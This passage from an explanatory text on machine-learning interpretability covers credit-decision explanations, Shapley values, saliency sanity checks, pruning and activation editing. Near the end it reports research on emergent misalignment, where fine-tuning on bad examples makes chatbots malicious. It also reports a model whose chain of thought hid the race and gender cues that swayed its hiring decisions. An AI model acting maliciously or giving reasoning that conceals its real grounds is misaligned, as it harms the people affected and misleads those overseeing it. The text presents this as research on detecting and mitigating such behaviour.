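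It is less clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system will be high-risk until December 2027, but an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

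Article 111, which was also amended, applies the Act to a high-risk system that was on the market before the Chapter III date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Taken literally, this benefits lenders by exempting every privately used credit-scoring system now in operation until somebody redesigns it. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those that assess benefit claims, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are redesigned. For now, a person refused credit by an automated system has a stronger claim under the GDPR than under the Act.

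### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for denying credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender who turns down an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of the required score.

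The official commentary on the regulation says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's time at the address was too short. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't withhold reasons because its model is too complex to understand. The rule covers only credit, and federal law places no comparable general duty on employers who reject job applicants.

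A lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs has to decide which four to name when explaining a decision to an applicant. The usual method is to calculate each input's Shapley value and report the four that lowered the score most.

### Dividing a score between income and debt

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group earns among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to machine learning, with the inputs as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

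Take a model that scores loan applications using only income and debt. With neither known, its score for an applicant is 0.50, the average over all applicants. With only her income known it is 0.60, with only her debt 0.40, and with both 0.45. How much each feature contributes depends on which becomes known first, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | Income's contribution | Debt's contribution |
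|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 |
| Debt first | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.075 | −0.125 |

The two averages are the Shapley values. They add up to −0.05, which is exactly the change from 0.50 to 0.45. For any number of features n, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only those features are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is how much adding feature i to S changes the score. With two features, S is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case has a weight of ½.

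Shapley proved that no other method meets four conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the total change. A feature that never changes the score must get zero. Two features that always add the same amount must get equal values. If a score is the sum of two models' scores, each feature's value must be the sum of its values in the two models. The method takes a lot of calculation, since 20 features already form over a million groups, so software works from a sample of groups or uses shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

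### How a correct calculation can mislead

Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more. The applicant reads that debt lowered her score by 0.125 and income raised it by 0.075, and concludes that she should pay off her debt and needn't worry about her income. Neither conclusion follows, because the values compare her with an average applicant and don't predict what would happen if she changed something. Paying off the debt might raise her score by far more than 0.125. A higher income might also be her quickest way to 0.60, even though her income already counts in her favour. To find out, someone has to run the model on the changed application.

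The values also don't show how the features interact. Income adds 0.10 when her debt is unknown but only 0.05 once it is known, so her debt halves the benefit of her income. The method splits this joint effect equally between the values for the two features.

The result also depends on the comparison group. If the lender compares her with applicants who only just passed, the score might be 0.61 with neither feature known, 0.59 with her income, 0.47 with her debt and, as before, 0.45 with both. Income now contributes −0.02 and debt −0.14, so her income counts against her instead of in her favour, even though she and the model haven't changed. The American commentary doesn't mention Shapley values, but it accepts either comparison group for choosing the reasons in a notice, so two lenders could follow it and give the same applicant different reasons.

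A deeper problem is defining what it means for a feature to be "unknown". Suppose a model uses only income and gives 0.80 to high earners and 0.20 to low earners. Half the applicants are high earners who live in the north of the city, and the other half are low earners who live in the south. One way to calculate the score for a southerner of unknown income is to average the scores of real southerners, which gives 0.20. For a southerner, income and district then each get −0.15, so the explanation gives district as much weight as income even though the model doesn't use district.

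The other way is to draw the missing income at random from all applicants. District then correctly gets zero and income gets the full −0.30. But this requires scoring high earners from the south, who don't exist, and a more complicated model may behave strangely on applicants unlike any it has seen. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that attempts to fix such problems introduce further complications, such as needing to know which features cause which.

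All of these problems can arise when the lender is honest, but an organisation can also give fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. Adebayo and colleagues used this idea to test heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals as they went. Randomizing every layer erased everything the network had learned, so a heatmap that still looked the same couldn't have been showing what the network had learned.

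Some heatmaps barely changed. One method that failed the test was guided backpropagation, which works backwards from the output like an ordinary gradient method but discards negative values at each layer. Its maps still showed a clear outline of the object after the researchers had randomised the upper layers. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. People find such maps convincing because the outlines match what they see in the picture. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of the picture, passed the test.

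Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later explained part of this in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). They showed that methods which pass back only positive contributions gradually lose information about the upper layers. Each layer multiplies the scores by a table of numbers, and if none of those numbers is negative, repeated multiplication pushes almost any set of starting scores towards the same pattern. Some versions of relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse tags, have this fault.

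Other researchers found faults in the test. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that one method, integrated gradients, had looked insensitive mainly because the comparison ignored whether scores were positive or negative. The comparison also included pixels that the method sets to zero by design. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative, noisy maps easily score well because noise differs each time. They also showed that the strongest activations in the lower layers tend to keep their influence after the layers above are randomized, so even a faithful map should stay partly the same. Several of these researchers had developed relevance propagation and so had a stake in the result, but their point about noise is hard to dispute. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that a method is good, although the test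 can still expose a bad one.

The same idea has since raised doubts about a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated procedure rated the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. The features may partly reflect patterns in the text, which exist whether or not the model has learned anything. A readable list of features is therefore not enough to show what a model has learned.

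### Using a model people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She makes the case in her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. If a simple explanation matched a complicated model in every case, she argues, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that doesn't always match is wrong for some people, and a person who receives it can't tell whether they are one of them.

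The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data that come as a table of meaningful columns, such as age, income and number of missed payments. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret, and it may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues had a computer search for the best short list of rules, and it found this one:

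- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

On data from a county in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. They may be unfair, since they treat young men more harshly than young women with the same record. But anyone can see this difference in the rules and object to it, and a defendant can check whether the court has counted their prior offences correctly.

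In a 2018 contest that FICO helped to organise, teams had to predict whether homeowners would repay a line of credit and explain their predictions. Rudin's team entered a readable model and found it about as accurate as the black boxes they tried. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if a readable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone selling a black box to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

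Critics reply that a readable model isn't always available. A pixel of an X-ray has no meaning on its own, so no short list of rules about pixels will diagnose pneumonia. Rudin's group has built image classifiers whose answers come with similar parts of training pictures as justification, but the network still computes similarity in a way that people can't read. No readable model matches the ability of a language model that reads job applications. An employer could have people record each applicant's qualifications in a table and apply simple rules to it, but this would take time and lose whatever the table leaves out.

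Even on tabular data, a readable model may only roughly match the accuracy of a less readable one, and a lender with millions of customers may care about a difference too small to show up in a contest. Readable models also take more skill to build, because finding a short list of good rules is a hard computing problem and someone has to choose sensible columns first. Lipton pointed out that a model of a simple type can still be too big to read.

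These replies are persuasive for pictures and free text, but much less so for ordinary consumer credit, where the data already come in a table and lenders have used points systems for decades. A lender that chooses a black box for consumer credit should have to show what it gains from the extra complexity. If it used a short table of points instead, it could tell a refused applicant how many points she lost because of her debt and how many more she needed. Researchers have separately tested whether such explanations improve people's decisions.

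## Removing redundant parts of a network

A short table of points is easy to read and takes little computation to use. A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes of memory, and the computer has to work through those weights for every token the model generates. Engineers would like to delete the weights that contribute nothing. If the engineering reason for interpretability is right, knowing what the parts of a network do should help them choose which ones to delete.

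### How pruning works

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network. Engineers score each part by how much it matters, remove the lowest-scoring parts by setting them to zero or skipping them, and measure how much worse the network performs. If performance drops too much, they train the network a little longer so that the remaining parts can adjust. Sparsity is the share of weights they have removed.

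Networks usually perform better after engineers remove individually chosen weights than after they remove the same share of weights in whole units. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when weights are removed individually, every unit still works with only its strongest connections.

The disadvantage is that multiplying by a table of weights that is half zeros takes as long as multiplying by a full one, unless the hardware can skip the zeros. Some Nvidia chips can do this if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a speedup on such a chip of about 1.6 times for individual multiplications but only 1.24 times for a whole model.

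### Attention heads with identifiable jobs

Some of the best-known evidence that networks contain redundant parts concerns attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns the tokens available to it weights that add up to 1, then collects information from them in proportion to those weights. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", a head processing "was" might give "dog" most of the weight. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel.

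In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied networks that translate from English. The encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, had six layers of eight heads. They used relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, to find the heads that contributed most, then checked what those heads attended to. Some nearly always attended to the word just before or just after. Others linked words by grammar. In the English-Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object picked it out 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common position. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

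To find out whether the other heads mattered, the researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained the English-Russian model further with this loss:

Loss = translation loss + λ Σ P(gate i is not zero)

The second term is the expected number of heads still in use, so a larger λ closes more gates. Closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the model's BLEU score by 0.15 points. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and the full model scored about 30. For film subtitles, which are simpler, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score. The heads with identifiable functions were removed last, and a subtitle model with only 17 heads left still had a head for every function the researchers had identified.

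The overlap between the heads with identified functions and the heads the model relied on is good evidence that the researchers had described the heads correctly. But knowing the functions didn't help them prune. The training procedure closed the gates without that information, so an engineer who had never looked at a head would have ended up with the same small model.

The spare heads did help during training. When Voita and colleagues pruned every type of attention in the model, from 144 heads down to 26, it scored 28.9, while a model that had the same 26 heads from the start scored 28.4. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds a similar surplus in a simplified mathematical model, where a trained network needs roughly one head for each hidden feature in the data and can work without the rest.

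Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without any further training. They scored each head by how fast the loss changes when someone turns the head down slightly:

I = average of |∂L / ∂ξ|

Here L is the loss on one example and ξ is a switch that is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. They took absolute values because otherwise a head that helps on some examples and hurts on others would seem unimportant.

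An English-French translation model could lose about 20% of its heads before its performance fell sharply, and BERT, a language model from Google, could lose about 40%. These shares are much lower than Voita's, probably because the remaining heads weren't retrained. The English-French model also depended heavily on the heads that connect the encoder to the half that produces the translation. Leaving only one of the 16 heads in the last such layer lowered its score by more than 13 BLEU points. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster when it processed many examples at once, but hardly any faster when it processed one at a time.

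### Three heads with the same job

Michel and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from the translation model's encoder. Only eight of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing four of those improved the translations. The other 88 heads were not all unnecessary, though, because the model would have collapsed if they had been removed together.

Suppose three heads carry the same information, and each adds 2 to the score of the correct next word, which needs a score of at least 1 to win. Removing any one head leaves a score of 4, so the output stays the same and each head appears to do nothing. Removing all three leaves a score of 0, and the model gets the word wrong. An engineer can avoid removing all three by taking out one head at a time and scoring the rest again after each removal. Once two are gone, the new score shows that the last one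 is needed. But this requires many repeated measurements, and it doesn't show which of the three to keep.

The importance of single neurons is even harder to judge. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that their effects cancel each other out, so researchers can't attribute importance to groups smaller than about 100 neurons.

The heads in the example do the same thing whether or not the others are present, but in self-repair, the remaining parts change what they do when another is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts during training so that the network learns to work without them.

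McGrath and colleagues also found late layers that lower the score of whichever word scores highest. Such layers could hide damage too. If a late layer halves the top word's score, ablating a part that contributed 2 to that score lowers the final score by only 1.

Self-repair helps a network survive pruning, but it also means that a part can look idle because it only matters when another part fails. If an engineer prunes the backup part first, removing another part may then do far more damage than the engineer expected from its score.

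### Removing whole layers

Each layer of a language model adds something to the activations it receives:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the list of activations entering layer l and fₗ(xₗ) is what that layer adds. If a layer adds very little, the next one would receive almost the same activations without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used this to choose which layers to delete. They compared the activations entering a block of n layers with those leaving it, using the angular distance:

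d = (1/π) arccos( x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) )

The distance is 0 if x and y point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so their distance is 0.25. The measure ignores length, so a block that only doubled every activation would score 0.

The procedure is short:

1. Decide how many layers, n, to remove.
2. Run the model on sample texts and calculate the average distance across every block of n consecutive layers, using the last token of each text.
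3. Delete the block with the smallest distance and connect the layers on either side.
4. If necessary, train the model briefly to repair the join, which the researchers call healing.

Gromov and colleagues tested the pruned models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions about many school and professional subjects. Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy until 45% to 55% of their layers were removed, when it fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The same drop occurred at about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

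On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the largest Llama-2 model got worse with any amount of pruning. Its accuracy on MMLU held up even when it had to write out its reasoning first, which counts against the explanation that damage builds up over a long answer. Gromov and colleagues therefore suggest that the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge and the deeper ones do more complicated computation such as reasoning. They call this initial evidence, and it comes from a single model and a handful of tests.

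The researchers also tried simply deleting the deepest layers, except the last. Without healing (retraining the model after the deletion), this worked much worse than using angular distance to choose which layers to delete, but after healing the two methods worked nearly equally well. An engineer who plans to retrain the model can therefore skip measuring angular distance.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) tries to measure how much of its depth a model uses. It calculates an effective depth for each of eight models and divides it by the number of layers. Models with a lower ratio could lose more layers before their predictions got much worse. This result is only suggestive, since it was weaker when the removed layers were counted as a share of each model's total. Effective depth was also worse at choosing individual layers to remove than an existing score that compares each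 layer's input with its output, so it may describe a whole model well without helping to decide which layers to cut.

Engineers can also misjudge the damage from pruning if they check only perplexity or only performance on tasks. Perplexity is a common measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution* examines models that write a chain of thought, and scores each part of the model by its effect on the final answer token. This score saturates, perhaps because the answer is almost settled once the model has written its reasoning. Pruning by this score destroyed the models' reasoning ability but barely changed their perplexity. In Gromov's experiments, by contrast, MMLU accuracy held steady while the prediction of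 ordinary text got worse.

### A simple rule against an interpretability method

The oldest way to score a weight is by its size. Sun and colleagues proposed a small change, which they call Wanda. It multiplies the weight's size by the norm of its input, which is the square root of the sum of that input's squared activations over some sample text:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

The pruning method Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input. If a neuron has a weight of 0.9 on an input with a norm of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on an input with a norm of 5, the scores are 0.09 and 0.5, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. It compares only weights that feed the same neuron, so at 50% sparsity it removes half of each neuron's input connections.

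Earlier researchers had found that a few activations in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest, so even a tiny weight on one of them can matter a great deal. Choosing which weights to remove therefore requires considering activations as well as weight size, as Wanda does. In Sun's tests on LLaMA-7B, removing half the weights by size alone raised perplexity from 5.68 to 17.29, while removing half with Wanda raised it only to 7.26. Wanda's scores took about half a second to compute, compared with more than three minutes for SparseGPT, a more complicated method that did about equally well. With 70% of the weights removed, however, Wanda's perplexity was 84.5.

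Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, replaced Wanda's score with each weight's score from relevance propagation. They removed half the weights of three models and did no retraining. Each cell gives perplexity, where lower is better, and then average accuracy on a set of tasks:

| Score used | TinyLlama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
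|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | 7.98 / 48.7% | 5.48 / 59.7% | 6.13 / 63.9% |
| Weight size | 24.42 / 41.4% | 16.13 / 51.3% | 206.82 / 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52 / 45.5% | 6.94 / 55.9% | 9.86 / 57.1% |
| Relevance propagation | 11.85 / 44.7% | 7.14 / 54.7% | 9.82 / 55.2% |

Wanda did better than relevance propagation on five of the six measures, and the difference on the sixth was tiny. Hatefi and colleagues report that relevance propagation can overtake Wanda when given more sample text. Wanda needs very little sample text. Sun and colleagues used it with a single sample and got a perplexity of 7.66 on LLaMA-7B.

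Understanding the inside of language models has helped with pruning. Wanda depends on the discovery that a few activations in these models are enormous, and this accounts for most of its improvement over pruning by weight size. Tracing each weight's contribution in detail brought no further gain on general compression.

Relevance propagation was more useful for the narrower question of which parts of a network a particular task needs. Hatefi and colleagues gave a small model sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the next word should be "Mary". They removed as many weights as they could while keeping the model's answers correct. With each method at its best settings, relevance propagation consistently left a smaller working circuit than Wanda.

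They also removed 100 neurons that mattered for toxic replies but little for ordinary text. Average toxicity fell and perplexity didn't get worse. However, the reply-by-reply results come from the same prompts they used to choose the neurons, so the effect on other prompts may be smaller.

Task-specific scores may also help with compression. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) switches off one attention head at a time, measures how much the loss on a task rises, and uses the results to choose which weights to remove. It reports better results than Wanda in most of its tests of maths, science and general reasoning. But those gains came from removing 10% to 20% of the weights, which saves little, and scoring heads one at a time wouldn't reveal that three heads do the same job.

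Pruning a large model should also be compared with using a smaller one. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA-65B with half its weights set to zero scored 66.7% on a set of tasks, slightly better than the intact LLaMA-30B at 65.4%. When the zeros had to follow a regular pattern that chips can exploit to run faster, the pruned model scored 62.8%, below the smaller model.

### What compressed networks forget

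A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop on a few kinds of input. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and removed the smallest weights during training. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity to separate the effect of pruning from chance. Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but in 637 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average. The losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

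The evidence is weaker at lower sparsity. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as affected if a difference as large as the one they measured would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 1,000 classes, about 50 would pass this test even if pruning affected all classes equally. They found 68 at 30% sparsity, not many more than 50, but 170 at 50% sparsity and 372 at 70%.

They then looked for the individual images that pruning affected, meaning those for which the most common answer among the pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the unpruned ones. At 90% sparsity, about one image in ten was affected. These images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly.

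Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of images affected and unaffected by pruning, without telling them which was which. The affected images more often contained several objects (59% against 40%) or required a fine distinction, such as between two species of crab (44% against 9%). About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the unaffected images. Some of what pruning removes is therefore memorised mistakes, and the researchers suggest that cleaning the data might be a better use of effort than adding weights to learn them. But pruning also affects unusual images with correct labels, which in a hospital might be those of patients with a rare disease.

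Pruned networks were also less robust to damaged images. In relative terms, the 90% pruned networks were about 5% less accurate than the unpruned ones on clean photographs, 8% less accurate on photographs with changed brightness, and 40% less accurate on photographs with one type of grainy noise. Pruning can therefore make a network less robust, although the engineering argument for interpretability is that it can help make networks both smaller and more robust. A network may need the weights that contribute least on ordinary images to handle odd or noisy ones.

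Engineers who only want a smaller file can instead use quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, for example, saves 75% of the space. In Hooker's tests, the two 8-bit methods significantly affected 119 and 144 classes, while removing 70% of the weights affected 372.

Pruning might improve robustness if it removed the parts that detect a shortcut, such as the fox detector's yellow marker. But ordinary pruning keeps whatever helps on the sample data, so if every fox photograph in the sample has a marker, the weights that detect markers will get some of the highest scores.

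## Editing out an unwanted feature

An engineer who knows which direction in the activations represents the yellow marker can remove that direction, even if it was useful in training. Researchers have tried such edits on problems ranging from a small classifier's use of gender as a shortcut to malicious behaviour in chatbots.

### The arithmetic of an edit

Let **h** be a model's activations at one layer, and let **v** be the direction of the unwanted feature, scaled to have length 1. The strength of the feature is **h** · **v**, and the simplest edit subtracts exactly that much of **v**:

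**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **v**) **v**

If **h** = (3, 4) and **v** = (1, 0), the strength is 3 and the edit gives (0, 4). Ordinary steering subtracts the same multiple of **v** for every input. Subtracting 3**v** would also turn (3, 4) into (0, 4), but it would turn (1, 4) into (−2, 4), which may push the model towards the opposite of the feature.

Zero isn't always a neutral value. If the feature's average strength is 1, the later layers have adapted to values around 1, and a zero may confuse them. Researchers can therefore set the strength to a chosen value b:

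**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **v** − b) **v**

With b = 1, the result is (1, 4).

Either way, every input now has the same strength along **v**, so later layers can't use that direction to tell inputs apart, though they may still be able to use another. If photographs with a marker also tend to have a higher second number, later layers can still detect the marker from the 4 that the edit leaves unchanged.

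### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested whether a person can remove a shortcut from a model by reading its features. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million weights. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the data did not indicate whether the classifier should learn profession or gender.

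Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Break the activations into features with sparse autoencoders, estimate how much switching off each feature would affect the classifier's answers, and keep the most influential ones. This left 67 features.
2. Have a person read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
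3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier a little more on the same data.

The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
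| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An agreement of 50% means the classifier's answers reveal nothing about gender. Concept bottleneck probing, the rival method, classifies a biography by its similarity to a list of named concepts.

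The two rows that use gender labels show how good the person's judgment was. A computer used everyone's gender labels to find and remove the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. This did no better than SHIFT overall and worse on the worst group. Removing neurons was much less effective, and the researchers couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to try SHIFT on them.

This is good evidence that understanding a network can help engineers make it more robust, but the conditions were favourable. A person can read 67 features in an afternoon, and gender is easy to recognise as irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so a person inspecting the features would have missed any shortcut represented only there. Someone who knows that gender is the problem can also collect biographies of male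 nurses, and training on balanced data did slightly better than SHIFT on the worst group. SHIFT is more useful when balanced data don't exist, for example if X-rays of sick patients never come from the same source as X-rays of healthy ones.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited much larger models. They gave language models real CVs with the names changed to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In the simple setting that earlier studies had used, the instructions worked, and interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by at most about 2 percentage points.

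The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for a chain of thought before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All the gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's description, which the researchers had suspected was the cause, made little difference.

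Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks found the race direction by running each open model on a separate set of short artificial scenarios and taking the difference between its average activations for Black and white people. They found the gender direction the same way. They then rescaled each direction to allow for how much each activation normally varies, and set every applicant's value along it to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 3 and −1, every applicant gets 1. They made this edit at every layer and every token.

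In the four open models they edited, the gap usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced bias on CVs that had no names but mentioned a college such as Morehouse, where most students are Black Americans. The researchers hadn't used colleges to find the direction, so the direction seems to represent race more generally than just through certain names.

The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, the set of exam questions that Gromov and colleagues used to test pruned models, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for two Gemma-3 models. Setting the strength to zero instead of the midpoint made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

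These results look better than those of Ahsan and Wallace, who found that switching off race features had little effect on realistic medical tasks. One possible reason is that Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace switched off only a handful of features. Another is that race is irrelevant to whether someone can do an IT job, whereas in medical records it is correlated with the risk of certain diseases. The hiring test was simpler than real hiring, since it typically lacked detailed job descriptions and compared only Black applicants with white ones and men with women. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet also can't make the edit itself, because only the model's owner can change its activations.

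### Controlling what a model learns

The hiring edit has to run every time somebody uses the model. Researchers have also tried to stop a model from acquiring an unwanted feature during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad financial advice, can make a chatbot give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

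Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes an unwanted direction from the activations during fine-tuning. In the earlier example, the later layers would receive (0, 4) no matter how large the first number was. Increasing that number couldn't reduce the training error, so the model would have to fit the examples in some other way.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, leave the feature in place and penalise its growth. They compared a normal model with a misaligned one and looked for sparse autoencoder features that had changed. They kept a feature only if steering with it could cause misbehaviour in the normal model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the normal model with an added penalty:

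Loss = task loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a feature's strength in the model during training and z₀ its strength in the original model. If z₀ is 2, a strength of 5 adds 9 to the sum, while a strength of 1 adds nothing. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

A strong penalty reduced emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data. The rate of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. That task was usually to give bad advice on one subject, so the model had to learn that fault without becoming malicious in general. But when fine-tuning went on for much longer, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

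A simple alternative is to stop training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this completely avoids emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. It didn't work for models trained to give reckless medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and couldn't be separated from learning the task. A penalty on specific features could be more useful in such cases.

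### Why adding a trait in training can reduce it

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can find one from just a written description of the trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Researchers prompt a model to answer questions as if it had the trait, then as if it had the opposite trait. Another model removes answers that don't fit. The researchers then run the first model on the remaining answers and, as for a simple probe, take the difference between its average activations on the two groups. This gives one vector per layer, and researchers choose the layer where steering works best.

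Researchers can then use the vector to monitor the trait or subtract it to suppress the trait. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering.

Suppose fitting the training examples requires a strength of 5 along the evil direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training would change the weights to raise the strength to 5. If researchers add a vector of strength 4 in that direction during training, the total is already 5 and the weights don't need to change. If they add 6 instead, the total is 7, so training lowers the model's own strength to −1 to bring the total down to 5. When the researchers remove the added vector, the model is less evil than it was before training.

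Real training is messier, but Grant and colleagues found the same pattern. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and had another model score its replies for evil from 0 to 100. The replies scored about 92 without preventative steering and 33 with it. A random vector of the same length barely helped. The researchers also calculated that training would initially push the activations towards evil without the steering vector and away from evil with it.

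To test whether this push causes the effect, the researchers left out the vector and reversed the push at every layer during one pass through the data. The model's evil score fell from 90 to 0.5. But removing the push entirely, without reversing it, left the score at about 90, so the model could also learn the trait by other routes, and the single-direction explanation is incomplete.

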